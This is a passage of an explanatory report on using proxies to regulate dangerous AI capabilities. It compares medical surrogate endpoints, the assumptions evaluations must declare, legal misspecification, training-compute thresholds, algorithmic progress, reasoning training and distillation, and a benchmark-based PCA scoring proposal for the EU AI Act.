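Even a well-measured relationship comes from past models, while the regulator wants to apply it to the next one. Schultzberg's method assumes that past cases and the next case come from the same population, which he calls the strongest assumption in the paper. That assumption is doubtful for a model stronger than any before it. If a dangerous task has ten steps that must all succeed, raising a model's success rate on each step from 60% to 80% raises its success rate on the whole task from under 1% to 11%. At 95% per step, the success rate on the whole task is 60%. A straight line fitted to the weaker models' results would badly underestimate the stronger model's.

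### The precedent of surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have dealt with these problems for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as tumour size, that stands in for an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. It lets a trial finish years earlier. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict criterion, under which a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

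To meet this criterion, the surrogate must predict the true outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) gives the second condition as λ(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = λ(*t* | *S*), where λ is the rate at which the true outcome occurs at time *t*, *S* is the patient's surrogate history up to then and *Z* is the treatment. Once doctors know the surrogate history, knowing which treatment the patient received tells them nothing more about the patient's risk.

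The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed them to save lives. The trial took patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. The drugs improved the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate. Prentice's condition failed because the drugs affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats did not capture.

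A surrogate can also predict which patients will do well without predicting which treatments will help them. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients. Patients whose tumours had disappeared after drug treatment later had relapses, deaths and similar events at less than half the rate of other patients. Yet a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events. One reason is that patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, whichever treatment they receive.

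The same distinction matters for AI. Larger and newer models do better at most things, so a virology score and the ability to help in a laboratory may rise together, and the score may rank existing models well. But suppose a developer removes virology papers from the training data. The score might fall sharply even though the model could still look up the papers and explain them to a user. Anyone using a lower score as evidence of lower danger needs to know whether lowering the score on purpose also reduces the danger, and a correlation across ordinary models doesn't show that.

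AI evaluators could also borrow the surrogate threshold effect from medical statistics. Weir and Taylor describe it as the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would justify concluding that the true outcome improves too. The AI equivalent would be how far below a threshold a model must score before a regulator can conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability.

Even in medicine, regulators often accept surrogates on less evidence. FDAnews' *Biomarkers Supporting Drug Approvals Lack Strong Supporting Data, Study Says* reports on a study of 37 surrogate markers that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists as usable in drug trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22, the researchers found no meta-analysis showing a strong association with the relevant clinical outcome. Buyse and colleagues explain that tumour disappearance in breast cancer can support accelerated FDA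 approval, but full approval still requires evidence of long-term benefit.

The analogy with AI fails mainly because medical researchers can eventually check a surrogate against the true outcome, such as deaths among thousands of patients. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused with AI, so researchers have to check one proxy against another, such as a benchmark against an uplift study. There are also far fewer AI models than patients, and many share a developer, training data and methods, so their results are only partly independent.

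AI also changes faster than human biology, although changing treatments can weaken a medical surrogate too. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatments' effects on the time before the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in their effects on survival across 10 early trials, but only 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing choice of effective later treatments may weaken such links. Unlike a patient's heartbeat, a benchmark score measures something made by a developer, who may have reasons to influence the score.

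### Assumptions that an evaluation must defend

If researchers can't check a proxy against real harm, they can at least state their assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should require this of developers who use test results to claim that a model is safe. It lists three assumptions for existing models. Forecasts about future models need four more, as well as the same three applied to precursors, which are milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones.

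| Assumption | What has to be true | Barnett and Thiergart's view |
|---|---|---|
| Threat coverage | Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps justifiable for misuse by people; harder for a model acting on its own, which may notice routes that people miss |
| Proxy task validity | A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous task | Perhaps justifiable for misuse; unclear how for a model acting on its own |
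| Elicitation | Evaluators have brought out the model's abilities adequately | Perhaps justifiable for misuse, if evaluators have better access than users; unclear how for a model acting on its own |
| Necessary precursors | Models must gain the precursors before the dangerous abilities | Not rigorously justifiable at present |
| Sufficient gap | Enough training compute separates the two for tests to catch the precursors in time | Not justifiable, because nobody can predict the gap |
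| Tracked inputs | Evaluators follow everything that improves models, including data and algorithms | Feasible if developers report honestly |
| Accurate forecasts | Evaluators can predict abilities from those inputs and test results | No track record yet |

The assumption about proxy tasks is stricter than it may look. In the example of 200 models, the proxy would have to catch all ten dangerous models, though it could also flag any number of safe ones. A model might break the assumption by doing the dangerous task in another way. For example, a model that fails a test of writing its own malicious code could still do damage with stolen passwords.

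Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, except where publication would itself be dangerous, and that outside experts review them. They also propose that development stop if tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the reasons are inadequate. They think many of the assumptions can't be well justified at present, so applying this rule strictly could halt much frontier development, including work on harmless models. Requiring disclosure alone is easier to defend, and it would still help regulators see which claims to question. For example, a developer might disclose that it tested for misuse by novices but assumed that experts would gain nothing from the model.

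### When the proxy is a legal term

A law can fail even if lawmakers understood the danger, because courts and companies apply the words and numbers in it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. An over-inclusive rule covers cases outside its purpose, and an under-inclusive rule misses cases within it. These errors correspond to false positives and false negatives. Some error is often worth accepting. A 55 mph speed limit penalizes some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

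The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was under-inclusive, and it was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it. Congress wanted to permit home copying of music while collecting royalties on digital recording equipment, and it expected digital tape recorders to become common. But the law's definition of a "digital musical recording" excluded music stored on a computer hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, an appeals court found that the law did not cover the device because it copied music only from hard drives. The court acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could avoid the rules by passing music through a computer.

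Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011. Its law defined driverless cars so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it.

American export controls on supercomputers are the closest precedent for compute thresholds. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. This limit measured speed, while training compute is a total, but both are proxies for what someone could do with the computation. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government had to raise the limit repeatedly, to 1,500 million in 1994 and 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then, buyers could also link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The controls restricted sales of ordinary machines without keeping supercomputing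 power from the buyers they targeted, yet the government kept the metric until 2006.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that compute thresholds for AI will probably soon cover some models they shouldn't and miss some they should. It says some such proxy is almost certainly necessary anyway. It recommends that lawmakers write the purpose into the rule, regularly review whether the proxy still serves it, and let agencies update the threshold quickly. The EU's threshold follows this advice more closely than those of the American states, which only the legislatures can change.

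## How well does training compute track what a model can do?

The supercomputer controls failed because a machine's speed was no longer a good guide to what its buyer could do. Training compute could also become a poor guide to capability if models trained with very different amounts of it turn out to be equally capable.

### Counting the operations

Training a network takes about six operations per parameter per token. Processing the token takes about two of these, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. So *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *C* is training compute, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about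 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the EU's threshold.

The formula leaves out the compute used for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others in the text. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) explains that this amount is usually small because developers train mostly on short stretches of text. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. For these models, *N* counts only the active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate its compute more than tenfold.

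The other method multiplies the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. *Estimation*, a methods guide from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, applies this method to ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI used roughly 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at 30% of that speed, the total was 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of peak speed, so a wrong guess about this share adds little error.

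The uncertainty is much larger when a developer publishes nothing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, combining all the low figures gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and combining all the high ones gives 7 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI labels its compute figures "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning it expects the true value to be within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively, in nine cases out of ten.

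When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores, as it did for several models when compiling its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. These estimates are useless for studying how compute relates to ability, because making them requires assuming that relation, and Epoch AI advises researchers to leave them out of such studies. A regulator that receives developers' own counts would have much better data than the researchers whose results follow.

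### How much of the difference between models compute explains

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The analysis separated the effect of compute from the effects of release period and developer. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

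Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among those of ten major developers. Much of the remaining variation was specific to individual models. After accounting for developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore match another from the same company trained with 4 × 10²⁶.

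Mertens and colleagues found that compute mattered more at the frontier, where it accounted for 80–90% of performance. They compared the best model of the earliest period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the latest, GPT-4.5, and estimated that training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between them. That estimate looks too high. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so a 5,000-fold increase would put GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several times the top of the range implied by its hardware. With a lower figure for GPT-4.5, compute would still explain a lot of the improvement, but less than they report.

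Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found a more even split in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Within a family of models trained in the same way, a model's score followed *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute and *b* reflects the quality of the training methods. The average *k* in three Llama families was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds 0.39 units, about 70% of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

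The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would contribute 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year. On these figures, compute accounts for about half of the improvement, and better methods and data account for the rest. This split is uncertain because compute and methods improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and because *k* is based on only twelve models.

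Epoch AI's index data include more recent models. The table lists twelve, all released between February 2025 and January 2026.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Margin of error | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 3× | 142.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 10× | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 10× | 146.5 |
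| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 10× | 141.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 10× | 144.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (updated) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 10× | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 3× | 140.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 10× | 148.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 31× | 144.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10× | 142.0 |
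| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 31× | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 31× | 147.4 |

Across these twelve models, the correlation between the logarithm of compute and the score is about 0.42, so compute explains roughly 17% of the variation. Errors in the compute estimates probably lower that figure, and twelve models is a small sample. But the first eight were all trained with between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and their scores differ by more than seven points, which is almost the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

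Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored one point higher. If the errors in the two compute estimates are independent, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to several thousand.

### Two arguments from 2024

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that compute was the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability, costs little to measure, and can be estimated before training. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning a developer's secrets. A developer also can't easily evade the measure, because using less compute generally makes a model weaker. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and wanted it used only as a first filter.

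Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, argued against compute as a proxy in an essay that July. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer based on the essay, argues that data quality, fine-tuning and new architectures can improve a model without more compute. It adds that risk also depends on how people use a model and what its developer has done to make it safe. As evidence, it lists small models that outperform larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B. Comparing them by size exaggerates the difference in compute. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters, but Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so Llama-3 8B took about a fifth of the compute.

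Cohere correctly expected that a growing number of models well below the thresholds would outperform models above them. Six of the eight models in the table trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP score higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁵. All eight score far higher than the original GPT-4, which scores 126 and took about 2.1 × 10²⁵. But Cohere was wrong that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds. Llama 3.1 405B passed the EU's threshold in the month Cohere's primer came out, and GPT-4 had probably passed it a year before that. A year after the primer, Grok 4 had probably passed the 10²⁶ threshold as well.

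Heim and Koessler's claims about measurement have held up better for developers than for outsiders. Outsiders could in principle verify compute, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical way to check them. Cloud providers' billing records already show chip types and hours, but a provider's records would be incomplete if a developer split its work between providers or used its own data centre. Software can recognise AI training among other workloads with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it against developers who try to disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own operations would need 18 months to four years of development and then about four years to become widespread.

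They also thought the link between compute and risk might weaken gradually as methods improved. That was a fair description of most algorithmic progress, but not of reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced a few months later.

### Falling compute requirements

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that needs *F* FLOP today will need *F* / *gᵗ* FLOP after *t* years. The table applies this formula to a capability that first appears at 10²⁶ FLOP.

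| Yearly fall in requirements | Cost after one year (FLOP) | Cost after two years (FLOP) | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 10× | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

All four rates have some support. Threefold is the central estimate of two statistical studies covered in Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Sixfold is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, whose results ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold depending on which Llama family they used to set *k*. The review's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. Sixtyfold comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit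 concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI tracked the model that reached each capability level with the least training compute and averaged the trends using subjective weights.

Tracking the model that reaches a given capability with the least compute is more relevant for a regulator who wants to know when less wealthy developers could reach a dangerous capability. But this approach depends on a handful of models and can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is an improvement of 5¹², or 244 million times. Statistical models avoid such results by making more assumptions. A common one is that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports a criticism that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

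*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to the move from LSTMs (an older kind of network) to transformers, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones. In the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern continues, a developer with little compute gains much less from new methods than the headline rates of progress suggest.

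However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. The experiments also didn't measure improvements in training data, which small developers can use too. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers over about two years, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Compute requirements seem to be falling quickly for small models as well, at least on benchmarks.

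### Reasoning training

Regulators could deal with steady algorithmic progress by periodically lowering the threshold. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind described three problems that this wouldn't solve. Some kinds of training add much more ability per operation than others. Developers also use compute in ways the usual count leaves out. And a model's abilities in use depend on more than its training.

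Their main example of the first issue is reasoning training, in which a model practises solving problems step by step and learns from whether it succeeded. They compared GPT-4o with o1-high, an early OpenAI reasoning model. From GPT-4o to o1-high, accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's original training compute. They believe that using the same amount of compute for further pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

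The comparison is partly guesswork because OpenAI has neither confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o nor published the compute for either model. The o1 model also reasons at length before answering, so some of the gain comes from inference compute. The benchmarks cover science and mathematics, where reasoning training is likely to help most. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives some independent support. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as training its base model.

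Epoch AI's review estimates that, on some benchmarks, the gain from early reasoning models was roughly equivalent to that from ten times more compute. If GPT-4o took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) speculates, then o1 took at most 4.4 × 10²⁵. A regulator using total training compute would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Later training usually added about 1% to the total, and at most 14% in the large models they knew of, and developers repeat it too often to measure it each time. This advice is now outdated. The joint article from 2025 reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed compute for pre-training. This growth also made model size a weaker guide to progress. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI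 used about 100 times more compute for each numbered generation of GPT than for the last, until GPT-5. The company used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Including post-training in the total, as the EU and the American states do, fixes the omission, but the total still counts all operations equally. It also becomes harder for outsiders to estimate. In reasoning training the model generates many attempts at each problem, and developers rarely publish how many, so 6*ND* alone no longer gives the full total.

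### Compute that the total leaves out

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student gains some of what the teacher learned from its much larger training run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. More recently, DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model, which then scored 94% on MATH and 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 97% and 72%.

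Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that many tokens takes 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, on top of the student's earlier training. Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 5,000 times as much.

These examples overstate the benefits of distillation because they cover only a few benchmarks. Distilled models often do worse at recalling facts, and the smallest ones lose the most. The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 scored only 34% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and that this is probably too little to make up for having ten times less compute. The reduction can be much larger if the developer wants only one narrow skill, which is the more worrying case if that skill is dangerous.

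Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write much of the training text for phi-4. Generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model. Mertens and colleagues estimated that Microsoft uses compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek. Some of Microsoft's apparent advantage may come from OpenAI's compute. Developers also spend heavily on reward models, which grade a model's answers during reasoning training, and on generating practice tasks for that training.

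The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, while Executive Order 14110 did not. Adding the compute used to train the teacher model would catch strong distilled models. But every small chatbot trained on a frontier model's outputs would then be assigned 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and the total would no longer distinguish weak distilled models from strong ones.

### Inference, tools and specialised models

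Users can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try more often. Suppose a model finds a working software exploit in 5% of attempts, and an attacker can check each attempt automatically. Fifty independent attempts give the attacker a 92% chance of success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). Repeated attempts help much less with a laboratory procedure, where each check may take weeks.

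The extra computation is tiny compared with training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a million tokens of reasoning from Llama 3.1 405B take about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, ignoring attention. Its training took nearly 50 million times that. Tools add ability with even less computation, and neither tools nor extra reasoning changes a model's training compute. The joint article cites OpenAI's o3, which scored much higher with tools than without, and Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's models access to a programmer's files and software.

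Specialised models can also fall below a general threshold because they have less to learn. Compute measures how much a model learned, regardless of the subject, and a model trained on DNA doesn't have to learn history or grammar. Executive Order 14110 therefore set its threshold for biological models a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations. A model with 7 billion parameters reaches that after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens of DNA. Many more organisations can afford training runs of this size, and they can copy each other's advances. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

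Among general models, compute also tracks specialised skills less closely than it tracks general ability. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with difficult mathematics problems, the gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles widened from 41-fold to 186-fold. If the same is true of biology or hacking, a compute threshold will identify dangerous capabilities less accurately than results on general benchmarks suggest.

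### Effective compute and combined measures

Effective compute, the measure behind the early company triggers, equals training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain over some reference method. If a developer's current methods are ten times as efficient as those of 2023, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶ in 2023 terms. A threshold set in effective compute wouldn't need to be lowered as methods improve, and Heim and Koessler agreed that effective compute would be a better proxy for risk than raw compute.

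It would also be much harder to measure. The efficiency gain has no single value, because it depends on the benchmark, the reference method and the size of the training run. Distillation complicates it further because a student model can be very efficient up to its teacher's level but have no advantage beyond it. An auditor could check the number of chips and the hours they ran, but to check the efficiency gain, they would need to train comparison models with the old methods or trust the developer's own experiments. Independent researchers' estimates already differ by a factor of ten or more, so a developer could defend a wide range of figures.

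A regulator could also combine training and inference compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues provide some of the theory by modeling reasoning as a search through a network of skills learned in training. They derive how often the search succeeds and how much compute it takes. In their model, as in many experiments, accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of inference compute. The best way to use that compute depends on the model's ability and the task's difficulty.

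That dependence means a regulator can't simply add training and inference compute together. Training happens once, but inference happens separately for every task, and each user decides how much compute to use. A developer could declare the most inference compute its own service allows, but if it has published the weights, anyone can run the model for longer on private hardware without the developer or regulator knowing. A more workable rule would require developers to test models at several levels of inference compute and report how quickly performance improves, but those tests need a finished model, so the regulator wouldn't have the results before training.

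### The strongest models of 2026

Developers have mostly not said how much compute went into the best current models. In September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the capability index, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By mid-November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, their successors GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 led. (Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index that month, so scores from before and after the change may not match.)

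The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in September was still Grok 4's, from July 2025. At the earlier growth rate of fivefold a year, the record would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Either growth has slowed or developers are keeping larger runs secret.

Training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP are certainly possible. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that such a run would occupy at least 200,000 chips. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and could finish one in about six weeks at 40% utilisation. Some leading models therefore plausibly used roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, although Anthropic's December disclosure shows that a developer can reach the frontier with far less. Training compute for the year's best models probably ranges from somewhat below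 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁷ or more.

Models trained with much less compute reach similar ability within months. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 five months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the compute by Epoch AI's estimates. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight index points. This gap suggests that compute still gives an advantage at the top, but the advantage may last less than half a year for a capability that first appears at the frontier.

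## Can general benchmark scores stand in for dangerous capabilities?

A regulator who doesn't trust training compute as a proxy can measure the finished model's general ability with benchmarks. Benchmark scores reflect gains from better algorithms, distillation and post-training that a count of training operations misses. General benchmarks are also cheap and safe to run. But they contain few questions about pathogens or hacking, so their scores can indicate danger only if dangerous abilities rise along with general ones.

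### Why scores on different benchmarks move together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that all 28 correlations between eight benchmarks were positive. Psychologists have long seen the same pattern in human intelligence tests and call the factor behind it *g*.

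Release dates account for some of this agreement, as Epoch AI notes and Zhu found. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the rest. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on many of them at once because customers want them all.

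Benchmark scores look much the same whether progress in one field carries over to others or each field needs its own training, but the difference matters for dangerous capabilities. If progress carries over, a model that improves at mathematics and programming should also improve at virology. Otherwise, it would improve at virology only if someone trained it on related work. Customers pay for help with drug design and security testing, so dangerous abilities could still rise in that case, but not necessarily in step with general benchmark scores.

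Researchers usually extract the common factor with principal component analysis (PCA). They start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no benchmark dominates just because its scores are more spread out. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

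In Epoch AI's data, the first principal component captured about half of the variation in benchmark scores, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting through software but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all Claude models.

The number of factors depends on the data. Kearns summarises two earlier studies. In one, a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. The other, of 29 models, found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

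### The 2025 proposal for the EU

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) turned this method into a procedure for regulators. It was written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to help identify models that match the most advanced ones, as the AI Act requires.

The regulator first chooses benchmarks that are widely accepted, public and unsaturated, and together cover diverse general skills. As a rule of thumb, a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. The suggested set has four tests with short answers: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. It also includes parts of SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software, and of MLE-bench, where they do machine-learning engineering.

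PCA then supplies the weights. If *xᵢ* is a model's score on benchmark *i*, *mᵢ* and *sᵢ* are that benchmark's mean and scale, and *vᵢ* is its weight in the first component, the model's overall score is the sum of *vᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *mᵢ*)/*sᵢ*. Everything except *xᵢ* is fixed, so the formula reduces to one multiplier per benchmark and a constant. In a worked example with 33 models and the first four benchmarks, it became:

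Score = 2.60*P* + 3.27*G* + 2.30*M* + 1.98*H* − 5.25

Here *P*, *G*, *M* and *H* are the model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH and HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1.

The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. The example uses GPT-4o, although Hobbhahn and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July 2025. GPT-4o's score is 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. The table shows some other results.

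| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.3% | 39.3% | 73.3% | 15.2% | −1.75 |
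| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

The benchmark score and the EU's compute threshold can classify the same model differently. DeepSeek-V3 scores well above GPT-4o, but even R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B took almost ten times as much compute, which puts it over the threshold, but it scores below GPT-4o. Since the Act's criterion is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, the benchmark score classifies both models more sensibly.

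The table also contains obvious errors. R1 is near the bottom because it often ran out of tokens before submitting an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed as solving 73% of the hardest MATH problems, slightly more than o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing results statistically, which may explain that figure. They describe the example as a proof of concept with many known failures. In real use, such errors would affect the results for every model, because the weights come from the same table.

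Small differences matter near the threshold. Four more correct answers out of 198 on GPQA Diamond would have put Mistral Large above it. When Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method by dropping each benchmark in turn, about 96% of model pairs stayed in the same order. This suggests that the overall ranking is stable, but many of those pairs are far apart, so the result is little evidence that models close to the threshold would stay on the same side.

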